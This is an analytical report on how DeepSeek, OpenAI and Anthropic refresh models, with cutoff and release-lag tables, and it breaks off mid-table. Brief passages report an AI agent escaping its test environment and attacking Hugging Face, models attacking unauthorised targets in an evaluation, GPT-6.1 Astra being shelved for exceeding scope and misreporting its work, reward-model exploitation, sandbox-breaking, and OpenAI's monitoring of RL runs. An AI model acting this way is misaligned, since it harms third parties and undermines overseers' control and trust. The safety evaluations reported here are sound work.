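R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, during which it wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and it began checking its work and trying other approaches. DeepSeek had rewarded only correct and properly formatted answers, but these habits helped the model produce more of them.

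R1-Zero was hard to read, mixed Chinese with English and was weaker at ordinary writing. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and then used reinforcement learning again. It then combined the model's best answers with other material to make about 800,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A final stage of reinforcement learning covered general requests as well as reasoning.

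No program can check whether an essay is good, so DeepSeek used reward models for general requests, as OpenAI had for GPT-4. It introduced these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because with more steps the model could learn to exploit them. OpenAI had a similar problem with thumbs-up ratings in GPT-4o. Some prompts for training the helpfulness reward model came from users who had agreed to share their data, so data from the deployment period can also enter training this way.

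Later, for V3.2, DeepSeek trained separate specialist versions of the base model on subjects such as mathematics, programming and web search, then used their answers to train one general model. The general model was slightly worse than the specialists until further reinforcement learning closed the gap. For V4, the general model instead writes its own answers, and training moves its word predictions towards those of the specialists. Both methods let DeepSeek work on several skills in parallel and release them in one model.

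DeepSeek now generates many of the tasks automatically. For V3.2, it created more than 1,800 practice environments for agents and 85,000 complex prompts. A developer can therefore update a model's skills without waiting for new text to appear on the web.

### Higher scores within months

DeepSeek reported large gains between releases that probably share a base. These are its own figures, in per cent:

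| Update | Days apart | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 to V3-0324 | 88 | 59.1 → 68.4 | 39.6 → 59.4 | 39.2 → 49.2 |
| R1 to R1-0528 | 128 | 71.5 → 81.0 | 70.0 → 87.5 | 63.5 → 73.3 |

The two rows use different editions of some tests, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

DeepSeek says V3-0324's Chinese writing follows the style of R1, which it had released only two months earlier. This suggests that traits can also pass from one branch of the model family to the other.

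In the clearest case, DeepSeek says it changed only the post-training of V4-Flash between the April 2026 preview and the 31 July version. Yet it describes the new version's results on agent tasks as "far exceeding" those of the V4-Pro preview, a model with more than five times as many parameters. V4.1-Flash improved even faster. In 37 days its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, rose from 36.8 to 42.6 without tools, and its ProgramBench score rose from 20.3 to 29.1.

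A developer's own tests usually favour its latest model, partly because the developer chooses which tests to publish. But the gains in the table are large and cover several kinds of problem, so they probably reflect a real increase in skill.

### Knowledge that stopped in July 2024

Over the same period, DeepSeek's models did not learn about newer events. The company states no cutoff for these models, but Pęzik and colleagues tested three of them with questions about dated news:

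| Model | Release | Detected drops in score | Time from last drop to release | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | 17 September 2023, 1 July 2024 | 9 months | September 2023 |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 15 July 2024 | 10 months | July 2024 |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 22 July 2024 | 13 months | October 2023 |

The last drop moved by only three weeks, while the release date moved by five months. With about seven questions a week, the three-week shift could easily be chance. Two Mistral models also have a drop on 15 July 2024, so the exact day may depend partly on the questions. If the original V3 has the same cutoff as V3-0324, its lag was about six months, and the lag had more than doubled by the release of V3.1.

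Some of the benchmark's release dates are wrong here too. Its tables list V3-0324 under December 2024 and R1-0528 under January 2025, the months the original V3 and R1 came out. If we used the benchmark's dates, most of the growth in the lag before V3.1 would disappear.

R1-0528 did better on the news questions overall, averaging 1.14 out of 2 compared with 0.89 for V3-0324. It refused 18% of the questions, while V3-0324 refused 40%. Post-training seems to have changed how much of its knowledge the model used, without adding any more recent knowledge.

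Tests at successive stages of R1's training show a similar split. Between R1-Zero and the finished R1, the model's rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, rose from 1,444 to 2,029. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 30.3% to 17.8%, then recovered to 30.1%. Its score on the Chinese version fell from 66.4% to 63.7%.

The result for V3.1 is more surprising, because that model had continued pretraining. *DeepSeek-V3.1 Released*, a guide on a small website, reports that this training used 840 billion tokens and was meant to lengthen the context and improve stability. Continued pretraining moves the cutoff only if the text is new, and DeepSeek may have used mostly older documents. DeepSeek attributed the model's better use of tools to post-training.

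V3.2's continued pretraining also taught the model to attend to 2,048 selected earlier tokens instead of all of them, which reduces the computation needed for long inputs. DeepSeek used the same mix of data as in an earlier stage of V3.1-Terminus's training, and V3.2 performed about as well as V3.1-Terminus. Its knowledge may therefore still have ended in July 2024, though the benchmark paper doesn't cover V3.2. If so, its newest knowledge was 21 months old when V4 replaced V3.2.

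### What a refresh can teach

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks the model can already do occasionally. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts. If it generates 16 answers during training, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%, so it will sometimes have a success to learn from. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is only 0.16%. DeepSeek attributes R1's success partly to V3's base model, which was trained on a lot of mathematics and code and could already produce plausible solutions.

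News is harder to learn this way. A model with no data on an election can still guess the winner, and a reward for the right guess would teach it that one fact. But it would almost never guess the exact number of votes, so none of its 16 answers would be rewarded. Someone who knows the result would also have to write the question.

Supervised fine-tuning can teach facts directly, since the examples can contain anything, but it uses far less text than pretraining. If each of the 800,000 examples for R1 were 10,000 tokens long, they would total 8 billion tokens, or about 0.05% of the text used to pretrain V3. A developer could fit a few thousand important facts into that space, but not everything people wrote about in the past year.

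A refresh is therefore a good way to spread a method across the fleet. If agents keep failing at a certain kind of software repair, the developer can build training tasks around it and have a better model ready within weeks or months. DeepSeek warned in January 2025 that R1 had improved little at software engineering because the tests took too long to run during training. It later made programming agents a main target of V3.1, V3.2 and V4. However, this approach requires lessons that a program or a good judge can score, and many lessons from ordinary work can't be scored that way.

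### Why DeepSeek still trains new bases

One reason to do more pretraining is to broaden a model's knowledge. DeepSeek concedes in *DeepSeek-V3.2* that the model knows less about the world than the leading closed models. It attributes this to using less computation in training, and plans to do more pretraining.

A new base also lets a developer change the model's size and design. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3. With an input of one million tokens, it uses 27% as much computation per token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory to store the processed input. DeepSeek added a simpler version of the method behind these savings to V3's base, but V4 combines it with several other changes that would be difficult to add to existing weights.

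Better training can also raise the starting point for every later refresh. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Flash's base model beat V3.2's on most benchmarks with less than half as many parameters. A stronger base model solves more problems at least occasionally, which gives reinforcement learning more correct solutions to learn from.

A developer has to repeat post-training for each new base model, though it can reuse the tasks and methods. DeepSeek released a preview of V4-Flash in April 2026 and took another 98 days to produce the official version. It retired that version 41 days later, when V4.1-Flash came out.

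## OpenAI from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2: when new versions carried newer data

OpenAI keeps the weights of its main models secret, so outsiders can't examine them as they can DeepSeek's. But it publishes a knowledge cutoff for each model. The cutoff was 311 days old when GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and 126 days old when GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. Several versions in between brought no newer data, so the lag did not fall steadily.

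### Ten models and their cutoffs

The cutoffs below for models up to GPT-5.5 come from *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), an independent list based on OpenAI's model pages. OpenAI gives the cutoff for GPT-6 Astra, and TecAdmin gives both GPT-6.2 dates. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) gives the same date for that model.

| Model | Release | Stated cutoff | Lag in days | Days the cutoff advanced |
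|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 30 September 2024 | 311 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 30 September 2024 | 408 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 31 August 2025 | 102 | 335 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 24 February 2026 | 31 August 2025 | 177 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 31 August 2025 | 186 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 1 December 2025 | 143 | 92 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | – | – | – |
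| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 126 | 150 (from GPT-5.5) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 18 May 2026 | 183 | 18 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 169 | 32 (from GPT-6 Astra) |

The entry for GPT-5.6 is blank because the model came out after the June list. If its cutoff fell between those of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, its lag was between 70 and 220 days.

Some models reached different users on different dates. The date for GPT-5.3-Codex is the day OpenAI added it to the API, so the lag may have been shorter for people who used it in Codex. GPT-5.5 reached the API a day after its release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations on 3 September and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users and the API over the following days, so for most people its lag was slightly longer than 126 days.

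Like GPT-5, the earlier GPT-4.1 had a long lag: it came out in April 2025, 317 days after its cutoff of 1 June 2024. GPT-5's stated cutoff looks about right, since Pęzik and colleagues found that the last drop in its scores on their news questions came in October 2024.

### Newer data every four months or so

The lag of each new model follows from the one before it:

new lag = old lag + days since the previous release − days the cutoff advanced

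GPT-5.1 came out 97 days after GPT-5 with the same cutoff, so the lag between cutoff and release rose from 311 days to 408. GPT-5.2 followed only 29 days later, but its cutoff was 335 days later, so the lag fell to 102 days. The lag then rose to 186 days with GPT-5.4 and fell to 143 with GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 show that the time between releases is a poor guide to how much newer the data is. OpenAI's training summary for GPT-5.2 says the model's latest data is from August 2025, so OpenAI had collected that data more than ten weeks before it released GPT-5.1 in November. GPT-5.1's knowledge still ended in September 2024, while OpenAI was preparing a model with eleven more months of data.

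The cutoff advanced four times between August 2025 and November 2026, or once every 117 days on average. That is more often than the once or twice a year that *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* estimates for major Western developers.

How long news takes to reach a model's weights depends on the spacing of the cutoffs as well as the lag between cutoff and release. The US presidential election of 5 November 2024 took place after GPT-5's cutoff. Going by the stated dates, its result first reached OpenAI's models with GPT-5.2, 401 days after the vote. News from late August 2025 arrived with the same release after little more than three months.

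If events are spread evenly between two cutoffs, their average delay is the later model's lag plus half the number of days between the cutoffs:

| Time of the event | First model in the table to include it | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to August 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 270 days |
| September to November 2025 | GPT-5.5 | 189 days |
| December 2025 to April 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 201 days |
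| May 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | 185 days |

The average is about 236 days, or nearly eight months, over the whole period and about 195 days for events since September 2025. The true figures could be lower, because GPT-5.6 or one of the smaller GPT-6 models may have included some of this news earlier. For example, if GPT-5.6's cutoff was as late as GPT-6 Astra's, the average in the third row would be 145 days.

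The third row also shows why release lag alone can mislead. GPT-6 Astra had a shorter lag than GPT-5.5, but unless GPT-5.6 carried newer data than GPT-5.5, the data new to GPT-6 Astra was slightly older on average at release. This is because its cutoff came 150 days after the previous one, compared with 92 days for GPT-5.5.

### Whether a new cutoff means a new base model

Developers can advance a model's cutoff by continuing to pretrain an old base, as OpenAI may have done for GPT-4o in January 2025, so a later cutoff does not necessarily mean a new base model. If every advance did mark a new base, OpenAI would have produced four in fifteen months, while DeepSeek took sixteen months to replace one.

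Two models with the same cutoff don't necessarily share a base, because a company can use one collection of text for several models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were separate models with the same September 2021 cutoff. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano have the same cutoff as GPT-5.4, but their names and prices suggest they are smaller models, which would mean they have different weights. Google gives January 2025 as the cutoff for both Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026.

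The cutoff is still useful evidence of whether a release has a new base. In an invented example, 30 of 100 releases have a new base, and 27 of those 30 also have a later cutoff. Of the other 70, 14 have a later cutoff because of continued pretraining. That makes 41 releases with a later cutoff, about two-thirds of which have a new base. Of the 59 releases whose cutoff did not advance, only three have a new base. An unchanged cutoff can therefore be fairly strong evidence of a refresh, even when a later one leaves a lot of doubt about the base.

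If OpenAI had started a pretraining run as long as GPT-4's the day after GPT-5.2's cutoff, it would have had one week left for everything else before release. As with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI probably did most of the pretraining before the cutoff, but it could have added the recent text to either a new base model or an old one.

GPT-6.2 Astra's cutoff is only 18 days later than GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI is unlikely to have trained a new base model just to add 18 days of text. It may have continued training the earlier model, or trained a new base model for some other reason on almost the same data. The 183 days between cutoff and release would have left time for either. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol came out on the same day but have cutoffs two weeks apart, so OpenAI probably prepared at least part of their training data separately.

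OpenAI describes its specialised models more specifically than its main numbered ones. It calls GPT-5.2-Codex "a version of GPT-5.2" optimised for coding. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* quotes the company as saying that GPT-6 Astra builds on advances in pretraining, and OpenAI also credits reinforcement learning and alignment work in its launch post. This description would fit a new base model well, but it would also fit an old one that OpenAI had continued to train with a better method.

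The titles of OpenAI's safety reports don't show whether a new version has newer data. OpenAI published GPT-5.2's report as an *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, even though GPT-5.2's data ended eleven months later than GPT-5's. It also published the report on GPT-6.1 Terra as an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Publishing a report as an update or addendum may only mean that the company used similar safety measures.

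Sullivan wrote in Fast Company that many releases in 2026 repackaged the abilities of earlier flagships. This is a judgement about what customers got for their money, and it could be true whether or not the models shared weights.

Of the main models, GPT-5.1 is the most likely to be a refresh. It had the same cutoff as GPT-5, and 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI presented it as warmer and more natural, which is a change post-training can make. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra probably all had some new pretraining, because fine-tuning examples can't hold several months of world news. GPT-6 Astra is the most likely to have a new base, but the public evidence doesn't prove it.

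Continued pretraining and training a new base model both put newer text into the weights. The choice between them therefore matters less for the delay than for how often OpenAI could repeat the process, since continued pretraining usually costs less.

### The pauses in August 2026

Safety concerns can delay a model that OpenAI has nearly finished, and its data cutoff gets older in the meantime. In mid-July 2026, an AI agent based on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules.

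According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it tightened security and expanded monitoring. It was also still holding back its "largest planned frontier RL run" until smaller runs and tests gave more evidence that the model would behave safely. OpenAI later reported in *Path to Astra* that it had restarted the large run on 28 August.

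The news agency AFP understood that the large run would produce GPT-6 Astra, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. But the statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* mentions the run without naming a model, and separately lists Astra as an upcoming model.

The dates also make AFP's reading unlikely. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting the run. OpenAI could hardly have finished its largest reinforcement learning run, tested the result and prepared it for customers in that time. It also states in its summary of the model's training data that it collected the latest material by 6 August. The run was more likely for a later model, or possibly for a later version of Astra.

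The two-week pause may have delayed GPT-6 Astra. If the model still needed reinforcement learning and no other work on it could continue in the meantime, the pause added 14 days to a lag that would otherwise have been 112 days. It added nothing if that training was already complete. Other restrictions could have delayed the model further, because on 18 August OpenAI was still holding back a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs until it could move them to more secure systems. The company said its stricter standards had significantly delayed frontier research.

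Some of the new safeguards also make later training more expensive. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. Automated systems check the models' activity and pass possible problems to other AI systems to investigate. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

Help Net Security reports that this adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models being monitored. Running models takes up a large part of reinforcement learning, because the model has to attempt each task before it can be rewarded. If OpenAI added no chips and a 30-day run consisted entirely of monitored activity, the run would take 36 days. The real slowdown should be smaller, since updating the weights also takes computing power and OpenAI can add chips.

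### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI held back another model in late September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had been due for release in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users about the work it had done.

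After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it attacks targets it isn't allowed to. OpenAI reported that, without the safeguards used in the released product, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. However, the company found a later version of Astra unsatisfactory at staying within limits. A newer model can do worse on something its predecessor appeared to do well, so the developer has to test each new version.

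OpenAI paused training for its most capable systems again in the autumn. It resumed training shortly before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, after cutting off the models' internet access.

OpenAI kept updating its smaller models. It released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, published a safety report on an update to *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October and released GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. For a time, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* listed Sol and Terra at version 6.1, while Astra, the most capable model, was still at version 6. It described GPT-6.1 Sol as performing nearly as well as Astra at a lower cost, which meant that many customers could get some of the improvements without waiting for the next Astra.

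OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days (about 11 weeks) after GPT-6 Astra. The four previous gaps between its best models ranged from about seven to twelve weeks, so this one was not unusually long. The release dates alone show little sign of the shelved model or the pauses.

The lag changed more, rising from 126 days to 183, because the release came 75 days later and the cutoff advanced by only 18. All the pauses happened after GPT-6.2 Astra's cutoff in May, so any delay they caused added directly to its lag. But they can't explain why OpenAI used so little newer text. It may have planned the model as a small update from the start.

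If GPT-6.1 Astra had the same cutoff as GPT-6.2 Astra and would have been released in October, shelving it delayed the newer data by roughly 17 to 47 days. Its lag would have been 136 days with a release on 1 October and 166 days with one on 31 October. If it instead had GPT-6 Astra's older cutoff, shelving it delayed its other improvements but no newer data.

GPT-6.2 came to ordinary ChatGPT conversations a little later than to the API, Codex and ChatGPT Work, where OpenAI first offered GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. On 23 November, OpenAI began rolling out a version for ordinary chats to paying users, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026). This version is based on Sol but optimised for everyday conversation. In OpenAI's tests, it followed complex instructions 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the GPT-6 model it replaced. If it kept Sol's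 cutoff of 1 June, its newest general knowledge was 175 days old when it reached the first of those users.

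## Claude from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5.2: a lag of two to five months

Anthropic released fifteen Claude models to the general public between September 2025 and November 2026, but the stated cutoffs for their training data fall in only five different months. All but one came out roughly two to five months after the latest cutoff Anthropic gives for that model.

The table separates the date up to which Anthropic calls a model's knowledge reliable from the date its training data ends. Most of the cutoffs come from Anthropic's model pages and help articles. The release date for Haiku 4.5 comes from the independent list *LLM knowledge cutoff dates*, and the one for Fable 5.2 comes from Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Anthropic states cutoffs by month, and the lags are counted from the last day of that month, so each could be up to a month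 too short.

| Model | Release | Reliable cutoff | Lag in days | Training data cutoff | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | January 2025 | 241 | July 2025 | 60 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | February 2025 | 229 | July 2025 | 76 |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | May 2025 | 177 | August 2025 | 85 |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | May 2025 | 250 | August 2025 | 158 |
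| Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | August 2025 | 170 | January 2026 | 17 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | January 2026 | 75 | January 2026 | 75 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | January 2026 | 117 | January 2026 | 117 |
| Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | January 2026 | 129 | January 2026 | 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | January 2026 | 150 | – | – |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | May 2026 | 54 | May 2026 | 54 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | June 2026 | 63 | June 2026 | 63 |
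| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | June 2026 | 84 | – | – |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September 2026 | June 2026 | 90 | – | – |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 October 2026 | June 2026 | 99 | – | – |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | June 2026 | 132 | – | – |

Anthropic's comparison tables give only one knowledge cutoff for each of the five models with a dash, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* defines it as the reliable cutoff. If a model's training data ran past that date, its lag from the end of the data was shorter than its lag from the reliable cutoff.

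### Two cutoffs that became one

Until February 2026, the two dates were three to six months apart. Since Opus 4.7 they have been the same wherever Anthropic gives both.

This makes it hard to say whether Claude's lag has improved. Measured from the reliable cutoff, the average lag fell from 213 days for the first five models to 99 for the ten since. Measured from the training data cutoff, the average for the first five was 79 days, or 95 without Sonnet 4.6, so the lag did not improve.

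Anthropic may have started training more heavily on recent text, which would make the last few months of data more reliable. It may also have become more cautious about the cutoff date it states. According to Anthropic's summary of Opus 5's training content, web crawling continued into July 2026, two months after the stated cutoff, which gives some support to the second explanation.

Anthropic calls Opus 4.5's knowledge reliable through May 2025, but outside testing also gives a reason to doubt that. The model did badly on Pęzik and colleagues' news questions about March and April 2025. Some of the low scores could be due to refusals, but a user who asked about that spring would still often have got no useful answer.

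Sonnet 4.6 is the exception to the two-to-five-month range, and Anthropic's own pages disagree about it:

- Anthropic gives a training data cutoff of January 2026 on the model's page, for a lag of 17 days.
- In a help article, Anthropic writes that the data ran until August 2025, for a lag of 170 days.
- In its Transparency Hub, which summarises each model's system card (the safety report published with it), Anthropic gives May 2025, for a lag of 262 days.

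The help article probably uses the reliable cutoff for this model and the training data cutoff for the others. The May date matches the Hub's date for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so it may be a leftover. A lag of 17 days is possible if only a little of the training material ran to January, and *LLM knowledge cutoff dates* warns that the model may know recent facts unevenly. It also gives the release date as 17 January, before the cutoff month had ended, but Box's *AWS Claude 4.6 Sonnet model card* confirms 17 February.

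### The lag grows until newer data resets it

Opus 4.7 has a January 2026 cutoff and came out 75 days after the end of that month. Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 have the same cutoff and came out after 117, 129 and 150 days. Opus 5 has a May cutoff, and the lag fell to 54 days. Fable 5.1 has a June cutoff, but so do the four models released since, and the lag has risen again to 132 days.

After Sonnet 4.5, four releases brought newer data: Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 (or Sonnet 4.6, if its January date is right), Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. They came 84 days apart on average, with gaps ranging from 39 to 143 days.

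News of an event that just missed a cutoff could take months to reach Claude. News from 1 September 2025 first reached Claude's weights with Opus 4.7, 227 days later, while news from 31 May 2026 arrived with Opus 5 after 54 days. Calculated the same way as for OpenAI's models, the average delay for events between August 2025 and June 2026 was about 127 days. It falls to about 100 days if Sonnet 4.6's training data did in fact run up to January. OpenAI's average over nearly the same period was about 195 days.

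A lag grows when a developer keeps the same cutoff for a newer model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash both have a January 2025 cutoff. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out within two months of that cutoff. Gemini 3.5 Flash came out more than fifteen months after it, a lag about three times the longest Claude lag measured from the training data cutoff. Google was clearly able to release a model soon after collecting its data, so the long lag of Gemini 3.5 Flash probably comes more from a decision to keep using old data than from slow training.

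### Fifty-four days

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* lists a release date of 24 July 2026 and a May cutoff for both kinds of knowledge. The gap between them is 54 days if the data ended on the last day of May, or 84 if it ended on the first. A full pretraining run for a frontier model usually takes about 90 days, and a run of that length would not fit into either gap, even with no time for post-training or tests.

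The amount of pretraining that must have come before the cutoff is

days before cutoff = length of pretraining + time from its end to release − release lag

If Opus 5 had 90 days of pretraining and then 30 days of post-training and testing, its pretraining began at least 66 days before its data ended. By the same calculation, GPT-4's pretraining began about 225 days after its data ended. If Anthropic instead made Opus 5 by continuing to train an older base model, most of the pretraining might have happened much earlier.

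Testing overlaps with training too. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners in April 2026, showed early signs of very strong general abilities during training. The table of contents of the Sonnet 4.6 system card lists a section headed "Iterative model evaluations", which suggests that Anthropic tested successive versions as it developed the model.

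Some of the work can start before the new model exists. For Fable 5, Anthropic built classifiers, separate AI systems that stop the model from answering dangerous requests. Outside testers made most of their attempts to break them on a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards. One firm found an attack on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version.

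Anthropic also shortened the lag by leaving some work until after the launch. It tuned Fable 5's classifiers to block too much, so that it could release the model both safely and quickly, and planned to reduce the false alarms later. It warned users that harmless requests would sometimes trigger the classifiers in the meantime.

Smaller models need less testing. Anthropic used only automated tests to assess Haiku 5.5's knowledge of biological and chemical weapons, without the human experts it uses for its strongest models, because Haiku was not at the frontier. It also used a lighter process to assess Sonnet 4.6. But Haiku 5.5 came out 99 days after its cutoff, so less testing doesn't guarantee a short lag.

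The dates in some 2025 model names give a rough idea of how long the finished weights waited before release. The independent model page *Claude Opus 4.5* lists that model's snapshot as `claude-opus-4-5-20251101`, and the model came out on 24 November. If the date in the name is the day Anthropic fixed the weights, the model was finished 62 days after the cutoff and released 23 days later. Haiku 4.5's snapshot is dated 1 October, two weeks before its release. But Sonnet 4.5's snapshot is dated the day of its release, so Anthropic may not have used these dates consistently.

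A short lag doesn't show how much text from April and May went into Opus 5, or whether the model saw that text in pretraining or only later. Either a full crawl of the web or a few thousand news articles added at the end could justify a May cutoff. Asking the model about news from specific dates would help tell the two apart, since a model trained on only a little recent text should know the major events of the spring but few of the minor ones.

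The stated cutoff date may also not apply to customer data, since Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* gives Sonnet 4.5's cutoff only for publicly available information.

### Same cutoff, possibly a different base

The models with a June 2026 cutoff include a Fable, an Opus, a Sonnet and a Haiku. Anthropic calls Haiku 5.5 a small model, so it is very unlikely to share a base model with Fable 5.1. The company probably collected one large body of text and used it to train several models.

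Anthropic's system cards contain little information about which models share a base. The one clear case is Fable and Mythos, which share an underlying model in each of versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

For other models, Anthropic's wording is too general to show whether it trained a new base. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls the model "an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8", even though Opus 5's cutoff is four months later. In its summary of the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic writes that the model "builds on Opus 4.7", which has the same cutoff.

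The company's descriptions of training don't distinguish a new base model from a refresh either. For every generally available model from Opus 4.7 to Haiku 5.5, it reports pretraining on large, diverse datasets and then substantial post-training. That would also be true of a refresh, because its old base was pretrained too. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the size, architecture, training data and methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

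Fable 5.2 looks most like a refresh. It came out 69 days after Fable 5.1 with the same cutoff, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports much better results. Scores rose from 32.4% to 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of difficult programming tasks, and from 17.9% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance work. These are Anthropic's own figures, and some compare results at different effort settings. DeepSeek's V4-Flash made similar gains through post-training alone, but a new base model trained on the same text could also produce them.

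### Finished, announced and available

The release dates in the table are the days when the public could first use each model. Some people had access earlier, and others had to wait.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and published a system card for it, but gave it only to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and Anthropic wanted defenders to benefit first. Fable 5, released two months later, was the first model of this class available to the public. Anthropic lists no cutoff for Mythos Preview, so its lag is unknown.

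Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 three days after its launch to comply with US export controls, which the Department of Commerce lifted on 30 June, according to the Opus 5 system prompt that Willison quotes. For someone who first tried the model when access returned on 1 July, the lag was 151 days instead of 129. Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions at no extra cost until 22 June, but the suspension took up much of that period.

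The suspension didn't delay customers' access to recent information, because Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were already available with the same January cutoff. Customers did lose Fable 5's greater capability for nineteen days, but the release lag doesn't measure that loss.

Opus 5 came out three weeks after access returned, but the whole episode happened after its cutoff. Anthropic therefore described the suspension in the system prompt and told the model that the note was its only source on these events. Without the note, the model might have denied that they happened.

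Fable 5.2 also reached some users before its launch. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report, says that selected partners had been using a preview for some time. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that several outside groups also tested the underlying model before release, including the UK AI Security Institute and METR, which measures what AI systems can do. The 132-day lag therefore applies to the public, and was shorter for these partners and testers.

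People who use Fable 5.2 still get older knowledge on some questions. When its safeguards block a cybersecurity request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 5 handles blocked biology requests. On the day Fable 5.2 launched, Opus 4.8's data was 282 days old and Opus 5's was 162. This affects few people. With Fable 5, fewer than 5% of sessions involved such a switch, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. But a security researcher who asks Fable 5.2 about a flaw discovered in the spring could get an answer from Opus 4.8, whose data ended in January.

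## How user conversations and agent runs reach a later model

A model's stated cutoff shows how recent its public information is, but not when conversations with users entered its training. Information from people's use of a model can reach a later one by three routes. The developer can train on chats and coding sessions that users have let it keep, on the feedback and bug reports they send, and on what people later publish on the web, such as code the model wrote or a forum post about a mistake it made.

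No developer publishes how long user data takes to reach a later model, so release dates and cutoffs can only set bounds. The first release that could have used a Claude coding session from mid-October 2025 came 40 days later. If the user had instead posted what they learned on a public website, it would have taken six months for a Claude model to be released whose cutoff clearly covers the post.

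### Anthropic's new terms in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic began asking consumers whether it could train on their conversations. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code when used through those accounts. New users chose when they signed up, and existing users saw a pop-up window. Anthropic moved the deadline from 28 September to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After that date, people had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

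The user's permission covers only new or resumed sessions. Anthropic could train on a chat from July 2025 if the user returned to it in November with the setting on, but not if the user never reopened it.

Anthropic presents allowing training as a free choice, while the law firm Goldfarb, in *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), described training as the default and told clients that they had to opt out. The default probably affects how much data Anthropic receives, because many people don't change their settings. Anthropic doesn't publish the share of users who allow training.

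The rules depend on the type of account and on what the user does:

| Data | Use in training Claude | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|---|
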